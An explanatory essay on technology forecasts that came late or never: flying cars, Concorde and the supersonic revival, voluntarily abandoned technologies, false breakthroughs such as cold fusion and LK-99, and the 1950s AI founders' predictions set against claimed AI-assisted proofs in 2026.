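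Critics can also question the grades. Communications satellites arrived on schedule even though they need rockets, which use a great deal of energy. Undersea cities may not need much energy, and the better explanation for their absence is that few people have a reason to live in one. It also doesn't follow that hostility to energy caused the levelling-off after 1970. Oil became much more expensive, so forecasts that assumed cheap fuel would have been wrong even in a country that welcomed energy use. Hall's defenders can answer that governments could have kept energy cheap by building more nuclear power stations.

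Regulation explains some of the delay today. EHang has a working aircraft and its certificates, but an accident involving another kind of aircraft held up its ticket sales. That delay affects sightseeing flights and taxis, though, and a government can end it by granting approval. If Hall is right, the household flying car is late for political reasons, which could change. It is more likely never to arrive if his critics are right and most people with a car and a motorway would not buy one anyway.

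## Supersonic airliners and other technologies given up after they worked

The supersonic airliner found paying customers, unlike the household flying car. Air France and British Airways began scheduled flights with Concorde, which cruised at twice the speed of sound, on 21 January 1976. *Concorde operational history* dates the last flights to 31 May 2003 at Air France and 24 October 2003 at British Airways. No airline has carried passengers faster than sound since. Forecasters in the 1960s correctly predicted that such aircraft would fly, but wrongly expected airlines to buy hundreds of them.

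### The market that forecasters expected

Britain and France announced Concorde in November 1962. Within seven months Pan American, the leading American international airline, had ordered six, and President Kennedy had announced a larger and faster American rival. Horwitch (1982), in *The Role of the Concorde Threat in the U.S. SST Program*, argues that fear of the European aircraft kept the American supersonic transport (SST) program going through the 1960s despite many problems, any of which might otherwise have ended it.

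Boeing won the contract in December 1966 with the 2707, designed to carry 300 passengers at 1,786 miles an hour. *The Supersonic Transport*, an FAA paper by Powers and Power from about 1967, estimated that the plane could enter airline service before the end of 1974 and that the potential market was up to 1,200 aircraft. The government would recover its $1.2 billion with the 300th delivery.

In August 1965 even a sceptical group of Pentagon economists predicted that airlines would buy about 100 American supersonic airliners by 1985 if noise kept them off many routes. Reservations seemed to support the optimists, as 26 airlines reserved 122 places in the queue for the 2707, according to AirlineRatings' *The supersonic airliner that turned into a white elephant*. According to Primal Nebula, the market forecast for Concorde was 350 aircraft, and airlines took options on up to 100.

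| Aircraft | Highest forecast | Reservations | Entered airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 2707 | 1,200 | 122 | 0 |
| Concorde | 350 | up to 100 | 14 |

Boeing gave up the swing wing on its planned supersonic airliner, the 2707, in 1968 and never finished a prototype. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted against further funding. The Soviet Tu-144 was the first supersonic airliner to fly, on 31 December 1968, but one crashed at the Paris air show in 1973. Aeroflot flew passengers in it for only seven months, on 55 flights, and stopped in June 1978 after another crashed on a test flight.

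Most airlines let their Concorde options lapse in 1973. Only the national airlines of Britain and France, the countries that built it, ever bought it. *Concorde History* puts the cost of the 16 production aircraft at £654 million, of which the two governments recovered £278 million, or about 43%. This excludes development, which cost much more. The governments could not find buyers for the last five aircraft and let the same two airlines have them for one pound or one franc.

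### Why it stayed small, and which reasons were permanent

In steady flight, the fuel an aircraft burns per metre is

F = W / (R × η × H)

A cruising airliner burns W/(RηH) kilograms of fuel per metre, where W is its weight in newtons, R is the ratio of lift to air resistance, η is the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful work, and H is the energy in a kilogram of kerosene, about 43 million joules. Halfway across the Atlantic, Concorde weighed about 140 tonnes, or 1.37 million newtons. Its R was about 7.5 and its η about 0.4, which was excellent for the time. The formula gives 10.6 kilograms per kilometre, or about 13 litres per 100 kilometres for each of its 100 seats. Measured over whole flights, including the climb, Concorde burned 14 to 17 litres per passenger per 100 kilometres, roughly four times what an airliner burns today.

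Much of the difference comes from R. Above the speed of sound, an aircraft makes shock waves, and the energy in them comes from its fuel. Dietrich Küchemann, an aerodynamicist who worked on Concorde's wing, proposed a rule of thumb for the best R that a designer can hope for at Mach number M (speed as a multiple of the speed of sound):

R ≈ 4(M + 3)/M

Küchemann's empirical formula for an aircraft's maximum lift-to-drag ratio gives 18 at Mach 0.85, the speed of a modern long-haul jet, 11 at Mach 1.7 and 10 at Mach 2. Engineers can improve on Concorde's 7.5, but supersonic aircraft will always have a lower ratio than subsonic ones because they create shock waves. This makes supersonic travel expensive but not impossible. British Airways earned an operating profit on Concorde in later years by charging New York passengers very high fares, although it had paid almost nothing for some of the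 aircraft.

The shock waves also reach the ground as a sonic boom. Powers and Power explain that heavier aircraft make stronger booms. They add that a boom weakens with roughly the three-quarter power of distance, so flying twice as high reduces it by only about 40%. In 1964 the government flew fighters over Oklahoma City 1,253 times, making eight booms a day at pressures of 1.5 to 2 pounds per square foot, about what Concorde later produced. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not live with eight a day, though Powers and Power thought people would come to accept a boom as they accept a car backfiring.

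The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) traces the decision to opinion surveys about the noise. Congress had cancelled the Boeing 2707 two years earlier, so the ban did not cause that cancellation, although lawmakers already knew about the sonic boom. The ban and similar ones elsewhere restricted Concorde mostly to flights between Europe and New York. Neither the bans nor the boom has to be a permanent obstacle, because governments can lift bans and designers may be able to weaken the boom.

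The price of oil quadrupled in 1973–74, just as airlines were deciding whether to buy Concorde, but by 1998, adjusted for inflation, it had fallen almost to its earlier level. Nobody launched a successor then, which suggests that expensive oil was not the main obstacle.

Concorde's small fleet was at first a result of its other problems, but it became a problem itself. The cost of spare parts, engineers and pilot training, which a normal airliner spreads over hundreds of aircraft, was spread over only fourteen. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people, and too few passengers returned when flights resumed in late 2001. In 2003 Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for the design, decided to stop supporting it. That decision ended Concorde, but a new supersonic airliner would start with its own production line and suppliers.

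### The revival

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months late. The proposed rule would allow supersonic flight over the United States if the boom at the surface did not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 18 times as strong, so its supersonic flights there would still be illegal.

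Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the FAA aims to finish its rule ending the ban, and a separate rule on take-off and landing noise, by mid-2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to allow boomless flights, but the Senate had not yet voted when the FAA made its proposal. Comments on the proposal closed on 17 August. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reported that environmental and noise campaigners were preparing to object.

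Colorado-based Boom Supersonic plans to meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 295 metres a second in the cold air at cruising height and about 340 in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock waves upwards. In calm air they miss the ground as long as the aircraft flies slower than 340 metres a second, or about Mach 1.15 at cruising height. Blick's *Concorde-Erbe* (2026) gives a maximum of Mach 1.3 for Boom's airliner, but reaching that takes a strong headwind, which offsets nearly all the extra speed. Between New York and Los Angeles, the technique would save a little over an hour of a four-and-a-half-hour cruise. Boom's XB-1 test aircraft first broke the sound barrier in January 2025 and flew without an audible boom on the ground a few weeks later.

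NASA is trying to soften the boom itself. Its X-59 has a long, thin nose that keeps the shock waves from merging, so people below should hear only what Rowe calls a "sonic thump" (*Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*, 2026). The X-59 has reached Mach 1.53, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. If the design works, it could allow faster flight over land than Mach cutoff does, although regulators would first have to decide how loud a thump people will tolerate.

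Boom's airliner, Overture, exists only as a design. The company wants it to carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7 for about the price of a business-class ticket. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and Boom has been developing its own engine since. According to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026), the engine's core first ran on 21 November 2026, on the second attempt, and Boom expects to test a complete engine in mid-2027. The core is also meant for power generation (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). Boom hopes that selling turbines to data centres will pay for the aircraft, but in September it lost the launch customer for its turbines, whose order was worth $1.25 billion.

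Boom's date for its supersonic airliner, Overture, looks unreliable. In 2016 the company expected its first passengers in 2023, and it now expects them in 2029, so the date has slipped by 0.6 years per year. By the same arithmetic as for fusion, if a date three years away keeps slipping at that rate, the airliner will arrive in about seven and a half years, in 2034. Scott Kirby, the head of Boom's customer United Airlines, said in October that "It's not going to happen in '29", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* adds that in March he had put the chance of its ever entering commercial service at 50-50, and that the factory Boom completed in 2024 has stood mostly idle.

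Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders, about as many as Boeing had reservations for the 2707. The airlines have paid nonrefundable deposits, but they do not have to buy the aircraft. The record of the 1960s is a reason to discount such numbers heavily.

### Technologies that people declined

Concorde's owners gave up a working aircraft. Other technologies look feasible, but people stopped developing them before anyone had a complete working version, so a scorer cannot be as sure that they would have worked.

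American engineers developing a nuclear-powered aircraft ran jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground in 1956. A modified bomber also carried a reactor on 47 flights, but the reactor never powered the aircraft. Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961 after about 15 years and a billion dollars. Shielding the crew added enormous weight, a crash could have spread radioactive material, and long-range missiles could do the same military job. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, attributes the failure of such aircraft to risk concerns and costs in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), though the costs alone might have been enough.

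Nobody has verifiably cloned a human being, though scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and two macaque monkeys in a project published in 2018. To produce the two monkeys, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. Many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, but the ethical objection depends partly on how many pregnancies fail, so a reliable method might weaken the prohibition. Prohibitions can also be broken, as happened with gene editing in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A court later sent him to prison. Restraint has so far prevented wide use of embryo editing.

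AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has looked for such cases to judge whether people could hold back dangerous AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines them as situations in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have investigated:

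- geoengineering, which means cooling the planet deliberately, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere
- nuclear power, in the countries that restricted it
- vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring annual benefits of $1–10 trillion at an annual cost of $1–10 billion. It attributes the restraint mainly to social norms and regulators' incentives, since people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. It also argues that limiting the use of a technology keeps it expensive, because manufacturers learn to cut costs by building more. Concorde fits this argument, since its makers stopped after 16 production aircraft.

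These cases are good evidence that restraint can last for decades, but weak evidence that it can be permanent. AI Impacts chose them because restraint had occurred, so they cannot give a base rate without a count of tempting technologies that people went on to use. In two of the three cases, the restraint was only partial. Nuclear power still supplies about 20% of American electricity, though in 1973 officials expected it to supply 55.8% by 2000, and researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. AI Impacts names uncertainty over who could have captured the gains as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance. For example, an oil company that paid to cool the planet would have shared the benefit with everyone.

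No one has investigated the remaining cases on its list. One is the airship, which probably lost to the aeroplane for ordinary commercial reasons. Maas has a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which also need more analysis. He argues that the true number may be higher, because people forget machines that nobody built. This is plausible, but the lack of records also makes it hard to know whether an unbuilt machine would have worked.

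Jeffrey Heninger, who did the three case studies, writes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and that there is much less evidence for a pause of 1,000 years.

### Scoring a technology that came and went

A scorer needs to distinguish an event, such as the first supersonic flight with paying passengers, from a state that can end and begin again, such as having tickets on sale.

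| Forecast | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A supersonic airliner will enter service | Arrived in 1976 |
| Concorde will enter service in 1971–72, as the FAA reported in 1965 | Arrived late, by about four years |
| The 2707 will enter service by the end of 1974 | Missed; Congress cancelled it before it worked |
| Airlines will operate hundreds of supersonic aircraft | Still waiting |
| Travellers can buy a supersonic ticket on the date of scoring | Abandoned, with a revival under way |

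Concorde counts as an arrival if the question is whether a technology will ever exist, so it adds nothing to the probability assigned to "never". If the question is about wide use, it counts as a failure so far but not as a "never", because the only permanent obstacle we have found makes tickets more expensive without ruling out a market. The nuclear aircraft and the human clone have not arrived even in the first sense, so a scorer should list them as "still waiting" and note who stopped them and why.

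Past pauses support this caution. According to Maas, electric cars had about the same share of the American market as their rivals in the 1900s, and they came back a century later with better batteries. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) found 18 plateaus, lasting from 5 to 53 years and averaging 21, in 11 measures of performance. It identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis, and some had not ended when the data stopped, so the true average is probably longer. Supersonic passenger travel ended 23 years ago.

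## Cold fusion, LK-99 and other false announcements

Concorde worked, though its owners gave it up. Newspapers have reported other technologies as finished discoveries when they had never worked. Some of the goals they were meant to achieve are out of reach, but usually for reasons other than the false announcements that sceptics cite.

### Richter and ZETA

On 24 March 1951 President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist with a laboratory on a lake island in Patagonia, had produced controlled fusion. A committee that Perón sent in 1952 found Richter's apparatus far too cold for fusion, and its radiation detectors registered nothing when he said a reaction was under way. The government closed the project that year. The announcement prompted the American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer to think about how to confine a hot plasma, and he designed the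 stellarator, a magnetic machine that physicists are still developing.

In January 1958 scientists at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, made an honest mistake about fusion. They reported neutrons from deuterium plasma in a ring-shaped machine called ZETA, and Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas. Instabilities in the plasma had in fact produced them by accelerating a few nuclei to high speed, while the rest stayed too cool to fuse. Harwell's physicists discovered this when they found that neutrons leaving in one direction carried more energy than those leaving in the opposite direction. They withdrew the claim in May.

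### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They measured more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could supply, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

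Physicists objected that fusion leaves products behind. Two deuterium nuclei normally fuse in one of two ways, about equally often. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV). The other produces tritium and a proton and releases 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of heat requires

1 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second

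If fusion had produced the heat that Pons and Fleischmann claimed, half of the reactions would have released a neutron, enough to give anybody standing beside the jar a fatal dose of radiation within hours. According to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the report of a panel that advised the US Energy Department, they claimed a billion times fewer neutrons than that heat required. Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, claimed to have detected neutrons at a rate close to the natural background, but no heat.

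Some supporters suggested that the energy went straight into vibrations of the metal, so no radiation escaped. The panel replied that fusion would still leave helium or tritium, and nobody had found nearly enough of either. It also saw no reason for the nuclei to get close enough to fuse. Deuterium nuclei in palladium are no closer together than the two in a molecule of deuterium gas, and the gas does not heat itself by fusion. Panel member Steven Koonin and a colleague calculated that year that deuterium gas with the mass of the Sun would produce only a few fusions a year.

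Because the equipment was simple, scientists around the world began copying the experiment within hours, and the panel estimated that Americans spent several tens of millions of dollars on it. Physics Today reported in December 1989 that attempts had failed at Los Alamos, MIT, Yale, Caltech and hundreds of other places. Groups in Hungary, India, Texas and elsewhere claimed to have detected neutrons or other particles, usually in sporadic bursts. Tests at Sandia National Laboratories suggest that some of these were false signals. In a 1989 summary for the Energy Research Advisory Board, Sandia's researchers reported no heat, tritium or neutrons from cells run for up to 45 days, but they did report unexpected bursts of false neutron signals.

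In July, less than four months after the announcement, the panel called the evidence unpersuasive in a draft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. In its final report in November, the panel opposed any special funding but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. It did not conclude that every claim had been disproved. Even the strongest supporters admitted that the effect appeared unpredictably, which meant they could always blame a failed experiment on some unknown condition.

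The Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again in 2004, at the request of scientists who still believed in it. Its *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* summarises the opinions of 18 reviewers, who split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess heat. The doubters pointed out that the excess was a few percent of the power going in, so a small calibration error could account for it. Real effects usually grow as experimenters learn what controls them, but most reviewers on both sides agreed that this one was not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade.

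The supporters now claimed they had also found helium-4 in five of the sixteen cells that produced heat. The amounts were barely above background, and air contains helium. Ordinary deuterium fusion makes helium-4 only about once in ten million reactions, and it emits a powerful gamma ray when it does. The supporters' theory therefore required this rare reaction to become the usual one, the gamma ray not to appear, and all 24 MeV of the reaction's energy to spread through the metal as heat. Two thirds of the reviewers who assessed the experimental evidence found it inconclusive, and one found it convincing.

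Google funded the most careful search, which brought together researchers from several North American institutions in 2015 and cost about $10 million, according to Pocketmags. The team reported no evidence of the effect in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019). The result left some doubt because earlier experimenters had seen heat only when they packed palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist on the team, told Discover in *What Is Cold Fusion?* that this state is hard to hold long enough for reliable measurements.

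In August 2025, Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia published a paper in Nature on fusion in palladium, but it does not vindicate cold fusion. The group's small accelerator, the Thunderbird Reactor, fires deuterium ions at a palladium target. Some ions lodge in the metal, and later ones strike them and fuse, so the fusion rate climbs and then levels off. The researchers then used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium into the palladium. According to Nature Asia (2025), the rate rose by 15% on average, and the machine produced about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input.

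The beam supplied the speed the nuclei needed to fuse, and the electrochemistry gave it more nuclei to hit. The experiment therefore does not show that fusion starts in palladium on its own. The researchers counted neutrons, as the University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) explains, and did not measure heat. A billionth of a watt of fusion power is about 1,700 fusions a second, and the group could detect a 15% change in that rate. Had the Utah cells produced a watt by ordinary deuterium fusion, the neutrons would have been impossible to miss.

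### LK-99

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance and expels magnetic fields. In 2023 no known superconductor worked above 133 kelvin (−140 °C) at normal pressure. Late that July, a team at the Quantum Energy Research Centre, a start-up in Seoul, posted two preprints, papers that no journal had yet reviewed. The team claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at normal pressure up to at least 127 °C.

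The team had two main pieces of evidence, a sudden drop in resistance and a video of a small disc wobbling above a magnet. *How Science Sleuths Showed LK-99 Isn't a Superconductor* (Garisto, 2023) describes how other scientists explained both within weeks. One edge of the disc seemed to stay on the magnet, whereas a levitating superconductor can be spun or even held upside down. Derrick VanGennep, a former Harvard researcher, glued iron filings to a disc of compressed graphite, and it behaved the same way. On 7 August a group at Peking University showed that its own samples were weakly ferromagnetic, like iron, which explained why the magnet lifted one side of the disc but not all of it.

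The drop in resistance came from an impurity, copper sulphide. For every part of LK-99, the recipe leaves 17 parts of copper and 5 of sulphur, which combine to form it. The Seoul team reported that resistivity fell tenfold at 104.8 °C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature because copper sulphide's resistance falls sharply when its crystal structure changes at about 104 °C. Even after the tenfold drop, the sample's resistivity was about a thousand times that of copper.

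Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S*, tested the effect of copper sulphide in LK-99 at the Chinese Academy of Sciences by comparing a sample that was 5% copper sulphide with one that was 70%. As the samples cooled, the resistance of the first rose smoothly, while that of the second dropped sharply near 112 °C but never reached zero. On 14 August a group at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart reported purple, transparent crystals of LK-99 without the sulphur, which were excellent insulators.

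Researchers refuted LK-99 in about three weeks, while cold fusion still has supporters, partly because the discoverers made different kinds of claims. The Seoul team gave a recipe that any laboratory with a furnace could follow, and described a property that a finished sample either has or lacks.

### Ranga Dias

In 2020 Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, reported in Nature that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen was a superconductor at 15 °C under about 260 gigapascals, roughly 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. In March 2023 he claimed the same for lutetium hydride with added nitrogen, at 21 °C and only one gigapascal. *Superconductivity 'damaged' as researchers look to move on from retractions* (Banks, 2023) describes how both claims were discredited. Critics found that Dias's group had processed its raw data by an unexplained method, and Nature retracted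 the first paper in September 2022 over the objections of all nine authors.

Other laboratories could not reproduce the lutetium result. A group led by Russell Hemley in Chicago reported supporting measurements, but on material that Dias's team had prepared. Eight of the paper's eleven authors then asked Nature to retract it, which the journal did in November 2023. Rochester had said that its early inquiries found no misconduct. A longer investigation by outside scientists, which ended in February 2024, examined 16 allegations and concluded that Dias had fabricated and falsified data, according to The Hindu. The university confirmed in November 2024 that he had left (Garisto, 2024, *Superconductivity researcher who committed misconduct exits university*).

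Bell Laboratories fired the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön in 2002 for inventing data on superconductivity and molecular electronics. An investigating committee upheld 16 of 24 charges against him (Durrani 2002, *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*).

| Announcement | Collapse | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Richter, March 1951 | Government closed the project in 1952 | Under two years |
| ZETA, January 1958 | Harwell withdrew the claim in May 1958 | Four months |
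| Cold fusion, March 1989 | Panel's draft found the evidence unpersuasive in July 1989 | Four months; some supporters remain |
| Dias, October 2020 | Retraction in September 2022 | 23 months |
| Dias, March 2023 | Retraction in November 2023 | 8 months |
| LK-99, July 2023 | Pure crystals in August 2023 | Three weeks |

### Claims since 2025

Similar claims have continued since LK-99. *Signs of Possible High-Temperature Superconductivity in Graphite Intercalated with Lithium-Based Alloys* (Ksenofontov, Minkov and colleagues, 2025) reported possible superconductivity at normal pressure between 240 and 350 kelvin (−33 to 77 °C). The signal came from less than 0.1% of each sample. The team argues that ordinary magnetism is a less likely explanation, but LK-99 showed how easily a small part of an impure sample can mislead. *AI-Guided Computational Design of a Room-Temperature, Ambient-Pressure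 Superconductor Candidate* (DEARDAO DeSci Collaborative Team and Ding, January 2026) predicted that a form of graphene would be a superconductor at about 310 kelvin. This prediction is based on calculation, and somebody still has to make the material and measure it.

Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) report stronger evidence in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*. In thirteen runs, they measured zero resistance in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen and saw magnetic fields suppress the superconductivity. If other laboratories confirm the result, the compound superconducts at 25 °C, though only under about two million atmospheres or more.

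The record temperature for superconductivity at normal pressure has also risen, to 151 kelvin, which is 18 degrees above the record that had stood since 1993 and about 140 short of room temperature. In *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (2026), Deng, Chu and colleagues squeezed a known copper-oxide superconductor, cooled it and quickly released the pressure, which preserved part of the temperature gain that the pressure had produced. Chu told Houston Public Media, in an interview carried in KETR's *These UH professors broke a record for superconductivity* (2026), that his group had kept testing until it was certain, because people lose confidence in scientists who announce too many breakthroughs. The record has risen unevenly, by 110 degrees between 1986 and 1993 and by 18 in the 33 years since. At the recent rate the remaining gap would take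 more than 250 years to close, but that rate is a poor basis for predicting when the next jump will come.

Microsoft's quantum computing programme has a longer history of disputes. In February 2025 the company claimed to have found the Majorana, a long-predicted kind of particle that it hopes to use to build a more stable quantum computer. A critique published in Nature in June 2026 argued that the software behind the claim gave inconsistent results. Microsoft rejects this, and Nature has not retracted Microsoft's paper, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft's quantum computing technology called into question, again*. The outcome will matter much more to Microsoft than to forecasts of quantum computing in general, because IBM, Google and others are building machines that do not need the particle.

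### How far a false claim should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody will ever make a superconductor that works at room temperature and normal pressure. Then LK-99 turns out to be false. Bayes' rule for the new odds is

odds of "never" after = odds of "never" before × (chance of a false claim if the goal is unreachable ÷ chance of a false claim if it is reachable)

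A goal this valuable attracts mistaken and dishonest claims whether or not anyone can reach it. Suppose the probability that it is unreachable starts at 20%, which is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the chance of at least one false announcement in a decade is 97% when the goal is unreachable and 95% when it is reachable, a decade with such an announcement raises the odds to 0.255 and the probability to 20.3%. Five such decades in a row would raise the probability only to 21.7%.

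| Chance of a false claim if unreachable | Chance if reachable | Probability of "never" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 95% | 20.3% |
| 80% | 40% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 67% |

False claims are not rare in fields that eventually succeed, so LK-99's failure is not strong evidence against room-temperature superconductors. The German chemist Adolf Miethe wrongly announced in 1924 that he had made gold from mercury in a lamp, 17 years before physicists at Harvard actually did. The false fusion claims of Richter and the ZETA team came decades before a laser experiment released more fusion energy than its beams delivered.

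A decade without a real success is evidence that a goal is unreachable. If the initial probability that it is unreachable is 20%, and a reachable goal has a 10% chance of being achieved in each decade, one decade without success raises that probability to 21.7%. The number of false claims researchers made in that decade doesn't change the result.

False claims should also make people more doubtful of the next one. Suppose there are 20 false announcements for every true one, and a second laboratory would confirm 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. After one confirmation, a claim has a 47% chance of being true, and after two independent confirmations, 94%. Hemley's measurements were weaker evidence than an independent confirmation, because a fault in Dias's samples could have misled both groups.

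On the day of the press conference, a forecaster could reasonably have given cold fusion a 99% chance of never working, because the claim required a new nuclear process that left almost none of the usual traces. The failed replications supported that judgement. However, physics rules out cold fusion less firmly than it does perpetual motion. Physicists have known since the 1950s that a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, can pull two hydrogen nuclei close enough to fuse at low temperature, although making muons takes more energy than the fusion releases.

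No known law rules out superconductivity at room temperature. Compounds of hydrogen and a metal have already reached about 250 kelvin under high pressure, and theorists had predicted this family of superconductors by calculation. David Ceperley, a physicist at the University of Illinois, told Banks after the Dias affair that he still thought such compounds had a good chance of eventually working at normal pressure. A vast number remain to be tried, and the failure of LK-99 ruled out none of them, since it is not a hydrogen compound.

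## What the founders of AI promised in the 1950s and 1960s

The founders of artificial intelligence (AI) had programs that worked, but they badly underestimated how long the next steps would take. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The workshop's organisers thought that about ten scientists could make a significant advance in two months. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) analyse this as one of five famous predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

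Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the most quoted forecasts. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and Newell worked there and at the RAND Corporation. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had written a program that proved theorems in logic.

### Four predictions for 1967

Simon announced the four predictions on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, and he and Newell published them in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). All four were supposed to come true "within ten years", or by November 1967. A forecast's multiple is the time the goal took divided by the time forecast, so a forecast that comes true exactly on its date has a multiple of 1.

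The first prediction was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. That was 39.5 years after the prediction, about four times the ten years Simon had allowed. The match was not for the title, but computers cannot enter the championship, so Simon's proviso applies.

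Chess was hard because the possibilities multiply so quickly. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead ten moves, five by each side, means considering 35¹⁰ positions, about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second and would have needed 160 days. Programs can skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, which in the best case cuts the number to about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million, and Deep Blue's time to half a second. A chess program of the late 1950s took eight minutes to examine about 2,800 positions. Even in the best case, it would have needed about seven months to look ten moves ahead.

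Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes an account that chess mattered so much to the founders because they believed anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, so the chess forecast came true without bringing what they had expected.

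The second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". In October 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem, a question about the algebra of logic that had been open since the 1930s. If that theorem was important enough, the prediction took 3.9 times as long as forecast to come true. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, classify this result and two later ones as brute force, in which a program generates candidates and tests them. Colton (2007) still used Simon and Newell's prediction to judge mathematical software.

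Two results from late 2026 are much harder to dismiss as unimportant. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution to the problem since 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal AI system. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof under the direction of mathematicians. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) quotes a mathematician who compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory.

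OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs step by step. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

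On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed it with Claude, the company's AI model. The next day, two organisations behind Lean and its library certified the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics.

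The Navier–Stokes proof fits Simon's wording better than the Riemann proof does, because the agents did more of the discovering. But UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that people have verified it less firmly. Either proof gives a multiple of 6.9. Dean and Naibo argued in 2024 that AI methods could settle only statements simple enough for a search to confirm. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about every whole number, so no search through cases could establish it. Their wider point still holds, since no program can settle every mathematical question, but Simon promised only one theorem.

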